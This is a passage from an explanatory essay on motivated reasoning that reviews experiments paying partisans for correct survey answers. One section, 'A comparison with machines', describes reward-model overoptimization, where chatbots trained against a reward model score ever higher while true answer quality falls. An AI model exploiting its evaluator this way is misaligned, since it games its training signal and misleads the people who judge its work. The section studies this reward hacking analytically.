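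The theories differ more over beliefs with small stakes and frequent feedback. Byrnes points out that most people do not fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Getting wet is a minor harm, but it follows directly from the mistake and happens to the person who made it, so people have many chances to learn. Like Caplan, he finds motivated reasoning far more common in politics, though checking a bag is also much easier than judging an economic policy. Brunnermeier and Parker's weather forecasters see the next day whether it rained, so the forecasters' accuracy supports the learning theory at least as well as it supports Brunnermeier and Parker's theory.

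For an outcome to correct a belief in this way, it has to meet five conditions:

- **The person observes it.** Someone who avoids the doctor may never find out that an earlier diagnosis was possible.
- **It is prompt.** A correction works best while the belief is still in mind. Byrnes notes that an idea can bridge a gap in time: the thought of getting lunch is present both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite. A belief that someone formed years ago and has since forgotten has no such bridge.
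- **The person can attribute it to the belief.** When the economy does badly under a party they support, voters can blame foreign markets or the previous government.
- **The person remembers it.** A correction has no lasting effect if the lesson fades, as some experiments find with unflattering feedback.
- **The believer bears it.** A manager who moves to another company before an overoptimistic project fails leaves the lesson to someone else.

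Byrnes retells a story from the therapist David Burns in which a fear was corrected without any payment. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights, so his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he came to love the work. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits eventually overrode the learned alarm because nothing bad was happening, and that this changed the evaluator. The story is one man's recollection, but it shows why observing the outcome matters. If Burns had climbed down after five minutes, he would have felt relieved and might have learned only that leaving helps.

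Bad outcomes can teach the wrong lesson in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* starts with someone who visits a place full of lions and gets mauled. Learning from the pain should make that person less inclined to go back. But if the same learning applied to perception, it would make them less inclined to notice lions, since seeing one is also unpleasant. Likewise, a frightening diagnosis could teach a patient either to distrust comforting thoughts or to avoid doctors.

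Byrnes therefore recommends changing how it feels to look for mistakes. People can make being wrong less painful, for instance by not treating opinions as part of their identity, and can take pride in being someone who checks. He thinks these habits often develop by themselves where people get enough feedback. Elsewhere people have to build them deliberately, and the wish to avoid bad news can interfere with that too.

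### A comparison with machines

AI developers have encountered a measurable form of evaluator exploitation. To train a chatbot, they often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when developers select too strongly for a reward model's scores. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then selected answers that the smaller models rated highly, in one experiment taking the best of up to 60,000. True quality rose at first and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept climbing, a pattern the researchers call overoptimization. They noted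 that independent, bell-shaped errors could not have caused the fall, for the same reason that merit keeps rising in the table above.

Training smaller reward models on more comparisons led to better answers and less overoptimization. The benefit came from new information rather than repetition, since four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

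The benefit of extra data shrinks quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much developers can improve answers with a given number of comparisons, and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large model standing in for people. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

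√min(log *M*, *K*)

Developers can therefore safely increase *K* only about as fast as the logarithm of *M*. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 15 percent. But Aouad and colleagues collected all the comparisons before optimizing, so their result does not show how well developers could do by repeatedly asking people to judge the answers that the reward model had scored too highly. That process would be closer to correction by outcomes.

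Developers can also reward a program for results they can check, such as correct predictions. In a comment on *Valence & Beliefs*, one reader proposed training AI systems to do well in forecasting tournaments so that they would be motivated to hold accurate beliefs. Events would then expose a pleasing but false forecast.

The comparison with people fails in several ways. The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed while the researchers optimized against them, whereas a person's evaluator keeps learning throughout life. Few people compare thousands of candidate beliefs, and their senses correct many false ones directly. A comforting belief also gives a person real pleasure, which counts as a benefit in cost-benefit models, while a chatbot's inflated score is a measurement error. These differences mostly suggest that people should be less prone to exploiting their evaluators than the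 machines were. However, people can often avoid the evidence that would correct them, whereas the chatbots had no control over which comparisons the researchers collected.

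## Survey experiments that pay partisans for correct answers

Paying partisans for correct answers tests whether an incentive changes their answers without correcting them. Partisans suit these experiments because the two parties' supporters want different answers to the same question. If payment brings their answers closer together, what they wanted to say or believe probably accounted for part of the gap. If the gap stays as wide, they may sincerely disagree or may not know the answer.

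### A model of cheering for a party

Bullock and colleagues built their experiments around a simple model. A Democrat has to choose between a pro-Democratic answer and a pro-Republican one. Let *p* be the probability, in this person's view, that the pro-Democratic answer is right. Let *I* be the payment for a correct answer and *c* the pleasure of cheering for one's party. The model measures *I* and *c* on a scale where giving an answer one is certain of is worth 1, even without payment. The two answers are then worth

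- (1 + *I*)*p* + *c* for the pro-Democratic answer,
- (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*) for the pro-Republican answer.

The Democrat gives the pro-Democratic answer when *c* is at least (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.3, so the Democrat thinks the party's answer is probably wrong. Without payment, they give it anyway if *c* is at least 0.4. A payment of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so someone with a *c* of 0.6 would give the party's answer when unpaid and the other answer when paid. But if *p* is 0.5, the threshold is zero with or without payment, so the money makes no difference.

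To reach people who don't know the answer, the researchers also paid some participants for saying "don't know." In the model, that response is worth the same whatever the person believes. In their worked example, a correct answer pays 1, while "don't know" pays 0.75 and gives another 0.5 in satisfaction from admitting ignorance, for a total of 1.25. For someone with a *p* of 0.5 and a *c* of 0.2, the party's answer is worth 1.2 and the other answer 1, so this person chooses "don't know."

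The model is based on the assumption that people who change their answer for money had been misreporting, meaning that they knowingly gave an answer they did not believe. But payment could also make people think harder or search their memory more fairly. A narrower partisan gap under payment is therefore evidence of expressive responding, but not necessarily of misreporting. Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions, for whatever reason.

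### The first experiments

Bullock's team ran their first experiment in October 2008, in an internet survey designed to resemble the American adult population. They analyzed the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans to questions on subjects such as the economy under George W. Bush and casualties in Iraq. For about half the participants, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a 200-dollar gift certificate, which the researchers valued at roughly 17 cents per correct answer. The partisan gap averaged 11.8 percent of the answer scale without payment and 5.3 percent with it, a reduction of 55 percent.

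The 2012 experiment on Mechanical Turk, with 795 partisans, gave a similar result. Across ten questions, the partisan gap was 14.5 percent of the scale in the flat-fee group and 5.8 percent in the group paid for correct answers, which is 60 percent smaller. Another group could also earn money by choosing "don't know," which paid between a fifth and a third as much as a correct answer. The gap in that group was 2.8 percent, about 80 percent smaller than in the flat-fee group.

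When participants were paid for answering "don't know," they chose it for 48 percent of their answers. They chose it almost as often when it paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer. Participants answered by placing a marker that covered a fifth of a line, so a blind guess would have earned about the same on average. Many apparently thought they could do little better than guess, although some may have preferred a sure payment to a gamble.

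The partisan gap fell from 5.8 to 2.8 percent partly because the researchers scored every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, which counted as complete agreement. If 48 percent of answers move to that point and the rest keep a gap of 5.8, the average gap drops to 3.0, close to the actual figure. Paying for "don't know" therefore showed that many partisans knew they were unsure, but it probably did not make the remaining answers less partisan.

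Payment also weakened the link between people's factual answers and their votes. In 2008, unpaid participants whose answers were one standard deviation more favorable to the Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to favor Obama. Among paid participants, the difference was 13 points. Some unpaid answers apparently expressed a preference for a candidate, so researchers who treat such answers as reasons for voting will overestimate how much perceptions of the facts affect votes.

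Prior and colleagues had begun earlier, with national samples that a survey company recruited by dialing random telephone numbers. In 2004 they offered some people $1 for each correct answer to five economic questions, and in 2008 they offered $2. The questions included the unemployment rate, the federal debt and how many people were liable for estate tax. Partisans made errors that flattered their party more often than errors that embarrassed it. The difference was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points with it.

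The 5.4-point fall is a reduction of almost half, but its standard error was 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to the removal of nearly all the bias.

In 2008 Prior's team also told some participants, without offering them money, that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was "really important" to the research. The bias was 9.9 points in the untreated group, 3.8 points in the group that could earn 2 dollars per answer, and 3.4 points in the group that read this appeal. The appeal apparently reduced the bias about as much as the money did. But in the 2008 gift-certificate experiment by Bullock's team, an appeal for accuracy did not narrow the partisan gap, as Malka and Adelman note in *Expressive Survey Responding*.

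Two other results from Prior's surveys help explain when payment works. Half of the 2008 participants saw questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Their answers were somewhat more biased, and payments and appeals had only about half as much effect on them, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Payments and appeals made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Among participants who received neither, those who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, but this pattern disappeared among those who received either one. This roughly fits Bullock's model, in which people give up a convenient answer for money only if they know it is probably false.

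### News headlines and the pandemic

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar offered people payment for correct answers and let them look for information before each question. The topics included climate change, gun sales, crime by immigrants and voter fraud. In *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (2026), Rholes and Wabitsch summarize the result as a one-third reduction in the partisan divide. In PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), Peterson suggested that the gap might shrink more on topics where being wrong has worse consequences for people.

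For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022), Peterson and Iyengar surveyed 1,447 American partisans in July 2020 about COVID-19 and five other political topics. Participants chose one of five news reports on each topic, read it, and answered a factual question. Some earned nothing for a correct answer, while others earned 25 cents or a dollar. On the COVID-19 questions, payment reduced the partisan gap of 21 percentage points by only about 10 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. On the other five topics, the gap was 32 points without payment, 23 points with the 25-cent payment, and 26 points with the dollar payment.

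Payment's small effect on COVID-19 answers suggests that most people believed the answers they gave. In Bullock's model, payment cannot change the answer of someone who thinks the party's answer is right. Of the people who answered a COVID-19 question incorrectly, 59 percent said they were very or extremely sure of their answer, compared with 71 percent of those who answered correctly.

It is harder to tell whether the danger of the disease had already made people more careful. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans differed about as much on COVID-19 as on the other topics, which suggests that it hadn't. But a mistake on most of these questions would not have put anyone at risk. People did not need to know whether the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, or whether Western European countries had more deaths per person than the United States, to avoid infection. On the question most relevant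 to personal danger, the parties agreed, and 81 percent of partisans knew that people aged 65 and over accounted for a disproportionate number of deaths. This was only one question, and probably an easy one. Partisan gaps were smaller among people who said they worried about catching the virus but larger among the elderly, for whom it was most dangerous.

Payment has a similar effect on how people judge political news. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, participants rated 16 headlines, half true and half false. Half appealed to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn a dollar for judging at least 15 correctly, or 50 cents for at least 13. The researchers measured bias by counting the headlines each participant believed and subtracting those that suited the other party from those that suited the participant's own. Payment reduced this bias by about 30 percent.

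Most of the change came from people accepting true news they did not like. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 38 percent of the true headlines that suited the other party, and paid participants accepted 52 percent. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines, whichever party they suited. People may have lacked the knowledge to recognize that these stories were false. If they had believed them only because they were not trying to be accurate, payment should have made them more skeptical.

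In the second headline experiment, the researchers also tested an opposing incentive by paying some people to identify headlines that supporters of their own party would like. Social media users have some reason to do the same. The people paid this way became somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and more willing to share stories that suited their party.

In all these experiments, payment reduced disagreement more than it improved accuracy. People who stop giving their party's answer may still not know the correct one. Payment raised the share of correct answers in Prior's surveys from 32 to 37 percent, and the number of headlines that people judged correctly in the first experiment from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. It did not improve accuracy in Bullock's 2012 experiment.

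### Forecasts that nobody can look up

One advantage of asking about the future is that nobody can know the right answer yet. Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, surveyed 1,162 students and alumni of an Argentine public university in the week before the first round of the 2023 presidential election, when prices were rising by about 12 percent a month. Participants forecast inflation, unemployment and the price of the US dollar under each of the main candidates. Half of them could earn extra chances to win one of thirty 100-dollar prizes by making accurate economic forecasts. The other half could earn extra chances by forecasting unrelated matters, such as football results.

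Marino Fages measured the gap between each person's highest and lowest forecasts. For the black-market price of the dollar, which Argentines follow closely, the gap averaged 618 pesos among people without an incentive for their economic forecasts and was 170 pesos, or 28 percent, smaller among people with one. The gaps for inflation and unemployment were also smaller with the incentive, but most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

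Careless or extreme answers, as well as partisanship, can widen the distance between someone's highest and lowest forecasts. The difference between forecasts for a person's most and least preferred candidates measures partisanship more directly, and it fell by 23 percent for the dollar forecasts. As with the news headlines, the change came mainly from less hostile judgements of the other side, since people predicted better results under candidates they opposed. People who cared only about accuracy could still reasonably have forecast a large gap between candidates, because one was the economy minister and another proposed to "blow up" the central bank.

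Rholes and Wabitsch studied inflation forecasts before and after the 2024 US election. Through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, they collected 1,000 responses in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and 1,017 in March 2025, under a Republican. About half of the first group also took the second survey. Everyone forecast inflation over the following year and received $2 immediately. A year later, some received another $4 regardless of their forecast, while others received up to $10 depending on its accuracy.

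Without an accuracy incentive, supporters of whichever party was out of power predicted much higher inflation. The table groups participants by whether the payment for their first forecast depended on its accuracy.

| Forecast of inflation over the next year | Democrats, mean | Republicans, mean | Democrats, median | Republicans, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, no accuracy incentive | 2.1% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
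| September 2024, accuracy incentive | 0.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, no accuracy incentive | 14.9% | −1.6% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| March 2025, accuracy incentive | 6.3% | −0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Rholes and Wabitsch compared all the forecasts, not only their averages, by calculating how far one party's forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the other's. In September 2024 the distance was 8.6 percentage points with a flat fee and 2.2 points with an accuracy incentive, a reduction of 75 percent. In March 2025 the distances were 18.2 and 6.1 points, a reduction of 66 percent. They conclude that incentives removed about 70 percent of the partisan gap.

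This is one of the larger reductions in these experiments, but much of it came from people with extreme forecasts. The median forecasts in March 2025 were 3.2 points apart without an accuracy incentive and 2.0 points apart with one, a reduction of less than 40%. Incentives mainly discouraged forecasts of very high inflation, which strongly affect means and the distance between distributions.

Partisan feeling must have contributed to those extreme forecasts, though some of them may have been merely careless. The incentive mainly moderated Republicans' forecasts before the election and Democrats' forecasts after it. Carelessness alone would not explain that switch, because the task was the same both times and only the party in power had changed.

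After their first forecast, participants saw the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecast and then made another. Among those paid a flat fee, Democrats moved about 95 percent of the way towards the Federal Reserve's figure and Republicans about 88 percent. When accuracy affected the payment for both forecasts, this difference disappeared, because Democrats moved less. Researchers who study how partisans respond to new information could therefore mistake a difference in how people answer surveys for a difference in how they learn.

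### Results from 44 studies combined

A reanalysis published in 2026 combined the raw data from 44 American studies of expressive responding, with about 71,000 respondents. It covered payments, appeals for honesty and several other techniques, and applied the same scoring rules to every study. On average, the two parties' supporters differed by 19 percent of the answer scale in the untreated groups and by 14 percent in the treated groups, a statistically significant reduction of about a quarter.

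Paying people for correct answers was the technique with the strongest evidence. Across 23 comparisons, it reduced partisan bias by about 6 percent of the scale, or a third of the original bias. Asking people to answer honestly or accurately reduced it by only about 2 percent of the scale. Letting people first state the opinion they presumably wanted to express, for example by asking whether they agree with a claim before asking whether it is a fact, also reduced it by only about 2 percent.

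Partisan bias was modest to begin with, compared with how much people's answers varied from one question to another. Across 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democratic and Republican answers was 0.81 in the untreated groups and 0.86 in the treated groups, where 1 would mean that the two parties' answers rose and fell together perfectly. Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs therefore had a good deal in common even when nobody gave them a reason to be accurate.

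In the combined data, the treatments' effect did not clearly vary with strength of partisanship or education. The treatments reduced the partisan gap by 17 percent among people who only lean towards a party, 27 percent among weak partisans and 21 percent among strong partisans, differences small enough to be chance. It would be natural to predict larger effects among strong partisans, who should enjoy cheering more, and among educated people, who should know better which answer suits their side. The education result makes Prior's finding about political knowledge less secure but does not contradict it, since education is only a rough guide to what people know about politics.

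The treatments had about a third as much effect on Black respondents as on white ones, even though Black respondents gave more party-friendly answers to begin with. This difference is unexplained, and it means that results from mostly white samples may not apply to everyone.

### Why the early estimates were larger

Payment reduced the partisan gap by an average of a third across the combined studies, well below the 55 and 60 percent reductions that Bullock found. The table lists the main experiments, which did not all measure the gap in the same way.

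| Questions | Participants | Reward for accuracy | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 2004 and 2008 | 885 | $1 or $2 per answer | 47% |
| US politics, economy and war, 2008 | 419 | Prize draw, about 17 cents per answer | 55% |
| US politics and economy, 2012 | 795 | 10 cents to $1 per answer | 60% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 1,447 | 25 cents or $1 per answer | About 10% |
| Other US political topics, 2020 | 1,447 | 25 cents or $1 per answer | 28% and 19% |
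| US news headlines, from 2020 | 2,092 | Up to $1 in total | About 30% |
| Argentine black-market dollar, 2023 | 1,162 | Extra chances of a $100 prize | 28% |
| US inflation, 2024 and 2025 | 2,017 | Up to $10 | 75% and 66% |

Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose questions to analyze. In 2008 Bullock's team kept only the eight questions, out of ten, on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed. In a small sample, chance makes some gaps look too large and others too small. Dropping the questions with small gaps probably makes the unpaid group's average gap too large, so the paid group's gap will tend to look smaller even if payment has no effect. The 2012 experiment largely avoided this problem because the researchers chose its questions based on answers people gave before learning about the payments.

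The 2012 experiment had a different weakness, which was that every estimated reduction depends on the size of the gap in a flat-fee group of only 156 people, including some who supported neither party. Later that year, Bullock's team repeated the question about unemployment under Obama in a national survey of 593 partisans. Malka and Adelman report that the gap was 36.6 percent of the scale without payment and that payment reduced it by 13.2 points. That 36 percent reduction is close to the average for payment in the combined data.

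The choice of topics probably mattered too. Most questions in the early experiments were about the economy, and the combined data show strong evidence of expressive responding on economic questions but little on COVID-19. People may have firmer beliefs about a current controversy than about what happened to unemployment several years ago. However, 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic, so apparent differences between topics could come from differences in technique, sample or year.

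The early use of Mechanical Turk, whose workers are not typical Americans, does not seem to be the reason. When the researcher scored all the experiments the same way, those run on Mechanical Turk showed slightly smaller reductions than those with other samples.

### Whether larger payments do more

There is only weak evidence that larger payments narrow the gap further, which they should do if partisans are restrained by the money a wrong answer forfeits. In Bullock's 2012 experiment, the gap was 56 percent smaller than in the flat-fee group when a correct answer earned 10 cents, about 40 percent smaller at 75 cents, and 80 percent smaller at a dollar. In Peterson and Iyengar's survey, a dollar narrowed the gap on other political topics slightly less than 25 cents did.

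The payment may work mainly as a signal to treat the questions as factual. Prior's team argued that partisans often treat factual questions as opinion questions unless prompted not to. Ten cents or a polite request might be enough of a prompt, which would explain why Prior's appeal worked as well as 2 dollars.

Bullock's model offers another explanation. If most people who know that their party's answer is false get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from giving it, a small payment will persuade nearly all of them to stop. Those who still give it either believe it or don't know the answer, and a larger payment gives them no reason to change. Both explanations imply that paying a dollar will change few more answers than paying a dime. Neither shows what would happen if someone stood to lose a month's wages.

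In a 2016 experiment by Robbett and Matthews, described by Malka and Adelman, 627 partisans answered political questions either alone or by voting in groups of 5 or 25. People answering alone earned a dollar per correct answer, while everyone in a group earned the dollar only if the majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 percent of the scale among people answering alone and about 13 percent among voters. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality predicts more bias among the voters, because they had less stake in being accurate when one vote might not affect the result.

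The gap, however, was the same in groups of 5 and 25. If the other members had voted at random, a single vote would have decided the outcome 38 percent of the time in a group of 5 and 16 percent in a group of 25, so a voter in the larger group had less than half as much at stake. People may respond more to being solely responsible for an answer than to its exact expected value.

### Looking up answers and guessing what counts as correct

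Payment could also narrow the gap by encouraging people to look up the answers, so researchers have tried to prevent this with time limits. Bullock's team allowed 20 seconds per question and added obscure questions that few people could answer without help, such as when Bangladesh became independent. Paid participants in 2008 did no better on these than unpaid ones. Prior's team allowed up to a minute in 2004 and slightly longer in 2008, and its results changed little when it left out the people who took longest.

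Some people probably looked up answers anyway, but this would have a limited effect on the gap. Suppose the true figure is 30, Democrats say 40 on average and Republicans say 60. If a tenth of each party's supporters look up the figure, the averages fall to 39 and 57, and the gap narrows from 20 to 18. The gap shrinks by the same proportion as the share of people who look up the answer. For this alone to explain a reduction of a third, a third of participants would have to do it, and their answers would become much more accurate. In Bullock's 2012 experiment, payment did not improve average accuracy, so looking up answers cannot explain the narrower gap.

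Asking for forecasts only partly avoids the problem of respondents looking up answers. Next year's inflation is not yet known, but respondents can still look up what professional economists expect. Someone who does this to earn a bonus may end up with a better-informed belief, but the change in their answer would not show that they had held that belief all along.

Payment may also lead people to report what they think the researcher believes, and this is harder to rule out. A Republican who thinks the government falsifies the unemployment rate can collect the money by giving the official figure. In the news experiments, professional fact-checkers decided which headlines were true, so a participant who distrusted fact-checkers could earn more by predicting their verdict than by giving an honest opinion. The COVID-19 survey paid people for rejecting the claim that the virus came from a Chinese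 laboratory, because the claim contradicted the scientific consensus in July 2020. Someone who knew the consensus but disagreed with it had a reason to misreport their belief.

Researchers can reduce this problem by naming the measure that will decide the correct answer, such as the official unemployment rate. The paid answers then show what people think the official rate is, which may differ from what they think is happening to the economy.

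Appeals without money provide another check, because they don't pay people to give answers they don't believe. In the fourth headline experiment, one group read a message saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms a person's reputation. This group accepted 44 percent of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35 percent in the untreated group and 49 percent in the paid group. The increase from 35 to 44 percent cannot be explained by participants guessing the fact-checkers' verdicts for money. But the message also promised feedback on accuracy, and a few participants may have wanted a good score as much as others wanted the dollar.

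## Whether paid answers are more honest or more careful

Suppose a Republican tells a survey in 2024, under a Democratic president, that unemployment is rising, but says it is falling when offered a dollar for the right answer. He may have been misreporting at first, saying unemployment was rising to support his party even though he knew it was falling. Or he may have made a congenial inference. Few people already have a view of the unemployment rate, so they form one when asked. He may have first considered only how badly he thought the president was doing, then thought for longer when offered the dollar and remembered that the shops in his town can't find staff.

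Only the man who misreported held the accurate belief all along. The man who made a congenial inference remembered enough to form an accurate belief, but he sincerely believed his first answer. The money changed his belief, and he may return to the convenient one when nobody is paying.

Whether paid answers are more honest or more careful also matters for elections. Prior's team argued that voters can still use facts they are unwilling to admit in an interview. But a person who reasons one-sidedly in a survey probably also does so when deciding how to vote.

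Some people know that they don't know the answer and give their party's answer anyway. They misreport by hiding their ignorance, but they have no accurate belief about unemployment to reveal. Asking people how sure they are does not settle whether they answered sincerely. Malka and Adelman point out that someone cheering for a party may claim to be certain out of enthusiasm, and someone who admits to being unsure may be making an honest guess.

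### Answers that contradict plain evidence

Some of the clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a survey in January 2017, after President Donald Trump had claimed that his inauguration drew a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds, labelled only A and B, and asked some of them which photograph had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats chose Trump's. Malka and Adelman report that 15 percent of Trump voters made this choice, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

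People had nothing to remember or work out, so they could hardly have reached these answers by inferring whatever suited their side. If 3 percent is the normal rate of careless mistakes, about 12 percent of Trump voters misreported what they saw. Ross and Levy later repeated the study, and the two results together are strong evidence that some people misreport.

Schaffner and Luks asked the other participants which photograph came from which inauguration. This time 41 percent of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters and 21 percent of non-voters. Someone who sincerely believed Trump's claim would have picked the photograph with the larger crowd as his, so many of these mistakes may have been honest.

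The 12 percent is hard to apply to other questions. Some people who would slant an answer about unemployment may be unwilling to deny what they can see. But the crowds were the subject of a very public quarrel that week, which may have made people more tempted than usual to give the answer that favored their side.

Researchers can also check people's answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail during the 2020 election campaign, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. People can forget how they voted and give the answer their party would like, but the evidence of misreporting remained strong in a later analysis of only people who had voted the same way in four elections.

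### Removing the reasons to misreport

A photograph or public record can settle only a few political questions. For the rest, researchers have tried to remove people's reasons for misreporting their beliefs. The simplest method is to ask people to answer honestly.

Malka and Adelman describe Adam Berinsky's experiments on two false rumors: that Obama is a Muslim, and that George W. Bush's administration was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2012, 32 percent of Republicans endorsed the Obama rumor, compared with 34 percent of Republicans whom Berinsky had asked to set their feelings aside. The same request lowered Democrats' belief in the September 11 rumor from 22 to 19 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. In 2014, he told some people that respondents sometimes claim to believe such things to say something bad about a politician. With or without this message, 34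 percent of Republicans endorsed the Obama rumor.

Berinsky also tested whether people would change their answers to avoid a longer survey. Without any inducement, 35.7 percent of Democrats in this experiment endorsed the September 11 rumor. When endorsing it meant five more minutes of questions, only 26.7 percent did, which might suggest that 9 percent had endorsed it only to support their side. But when rejecting the rumor meant five more minutes, endorsement rose to 41.3 percent. Between 5 and 6 percent of Democrats would apparently give whichever answer let them finish sooner. After subtracting them, Berinsky estimated that 3.5 percent had been misreporting. Using the same calculation, he found no misreporting among Republicans about the Obama rumor.

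Some people will say whatever saves them time, and some will say whatever earns them money. Experiments that pay only for correct answers lack a comparable group paid for wrong answers, which would show how many people say whatever earns them money.

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some people get the same list as the others plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has to admit to it. In Berinsky's list experiment, Republicans agreed with an average of 2.02 statements out of four. Adding the rumor about Obama raised the average to 2.40, which implies that about 37 percent believed it. When he asked directly, 44 percent said they did.

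The 7-point difference might be misreporting. However, the share of Democrats calling Obama a Muslim was 4 percent on the list and 13 percent when asked directly, and it is hard to see why Democrats would enjoy saying this falsely. List experiments give imprecise estimates, and none of those in the 44-study reanalysis found clear evidence of expressive responding. They also hide answers only from other people, so they would not stop anyone who privately enjoys giving the party's answer.

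A different method lets people express their feelings separately from their answer to the main question. Yair and Huber asked partisans to rate the attractiveness of a person in a profile. On a seven-point scale, Democrats rated Republicans and Trump supporters almost one point lower than people whose profiles didn't mention politics. The bias fell by 48 percent when Democrats could first express their feelings about the person's politics, or knew they could do so later. Republicans showed no bias to begin with. Nobody was paid to think carefully, so some Democrats had probably been using the ratings to express disapproval. But the extra question may also have made it clearer that the ratings were about looks and not character.

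### Whether payment changes how people reason

Another approach is to announce the payment only after people have read the question. By then they have started to form an answer, with whatever bias they bring, and the money mainly gives them a reason to report it honestly. Kunda's review supports this reasoning, since warnings to be accurate did not improve people's judgement if they came after the evidence. The method works only for the first question in a survey, because people then expect to be paid for the others. It also doesn't stop people from thinking again before they answer.

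Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, two of the researchers on Prior's team, used this timing in tests of how partisans read numerical data. Participants saw the results of a study on whether bans on carrying concealed guns were linked to more or less crime, or whether higher minimum wages were linked to more or fewer jobs. They then said what the results showed, and some earned 10 cents for a correct answer. Payment made no difference when the results suited a participant's views. The table, based on figures from Malka and Adelman, covers participants whose views the results contradicted.

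| Participants who saw unwelcome results | Correct without payment | Correct with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of concealed carry, first two studies | 42.6% | 40.1% |
| Opponents of concealed carry, first two studies | 41.0% | 57.0% |
| Supporters of concealed carry, third study | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| Opponents of concealed carry, third study | 25.6% | 32.5% |
| Opponents of a higher minimum wage | 62.0% | 70.4% |
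| Supporters of a higher minimum wage | 87.0% | 86.3% |

Payment clearly helped in three of the six comparisons, and the average gain was 4.6 percentage points. In those three groups, between 7 and 16 percent of participants could apparently read the results correctly but did so, or admitted to it, only when paid. It is unclear why 10 cents moved opponents of concealed carry but not supporters. Participants who acknowledged an unwelcome result tended to dismiss the study as not credible, so reading the numbers correctly did not bring them much closer to changing their minds.

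Peterson and Iyengar checked whether payment changed what people read. In their surveys of 2018 and 2019, where payment cut the partisan gap by about a third, participants could consult one of five sources before answering each question: one left-leaning, one right-leaning, one expert and two mainstream. Payment did not make participants less keen on sources that favored their own party, as it should have if it had made them reason more evenly. The researchers found the same in their later survey about COVID-19.

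This makes misreporting a more likely explanation for the smaller gap, but it tests only one way reasoning could improve. A person might choose the same friendly source but read it more critically, or search their memory more fairly afterwards.

### Belief in a stolen election

If neither payment nor any other method changes people's answers, the simplest conclusion is that they believe what they say. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) applied several methods to the false claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election. Its four surveys, run on Mechanical Turk between November 2020 and September 2021, had nearly 14,000 respondents in total.

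In one survey, 55 percent of Republicans agreed that Joe Biden had won only because of fraud. A list experiment put the figure at 53 percent, although its margin of error means that as many as 12 percent could have been misreporting. Asking respondents to be honest moved Republicans' average belief by less than 2 percent of the scale. Letting some respondents first say whether any fraud had occurred, or whether electing Biden was the wrong decision, did not reduce Republicans' belief that fraud had decided the result.

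Graham and Yair let people bet on predictions that followed from the claim, to avoid rewarding them for guessing the researchers' views. In late November 2020, Trump and his allies were saying that evidence of fraud would overturn the result, and 26.6 percent of Republicans predicted that he would still be president on January 21. The same respondents then chose between two tickets for a 100-dollar draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9 percent of Republicans. About a fifth of those who predicted that he would stay in office seem not to have thought it the most likely outcome.

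By July 2021, a rumor was circulating that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans offered no prize, 14.9 percent predicted that he would. In a separate group choosing tickets for a $500 draw, 14.5 percent bet on it.

The second result is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. About 8 percent of Democrats also predicted Trump's return, with or without the prize, and many of them were presumably answering carelessly. If Republicans were equally careless, only about 7 percent of them made the prediction for political reasons, and the prize could have deterred up to half of that group within the margin of error. The stakes were also small, since thousands of people were in the draw and a winning prediction was worth about 10 cents on average. And most Republicans who believed in the fraud did not predict Trump's return, so we can learn little about them from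 the bets. As Graham and Yair note, someone could sincerely expect proof of fraud without expecting it to put Trump back in office.

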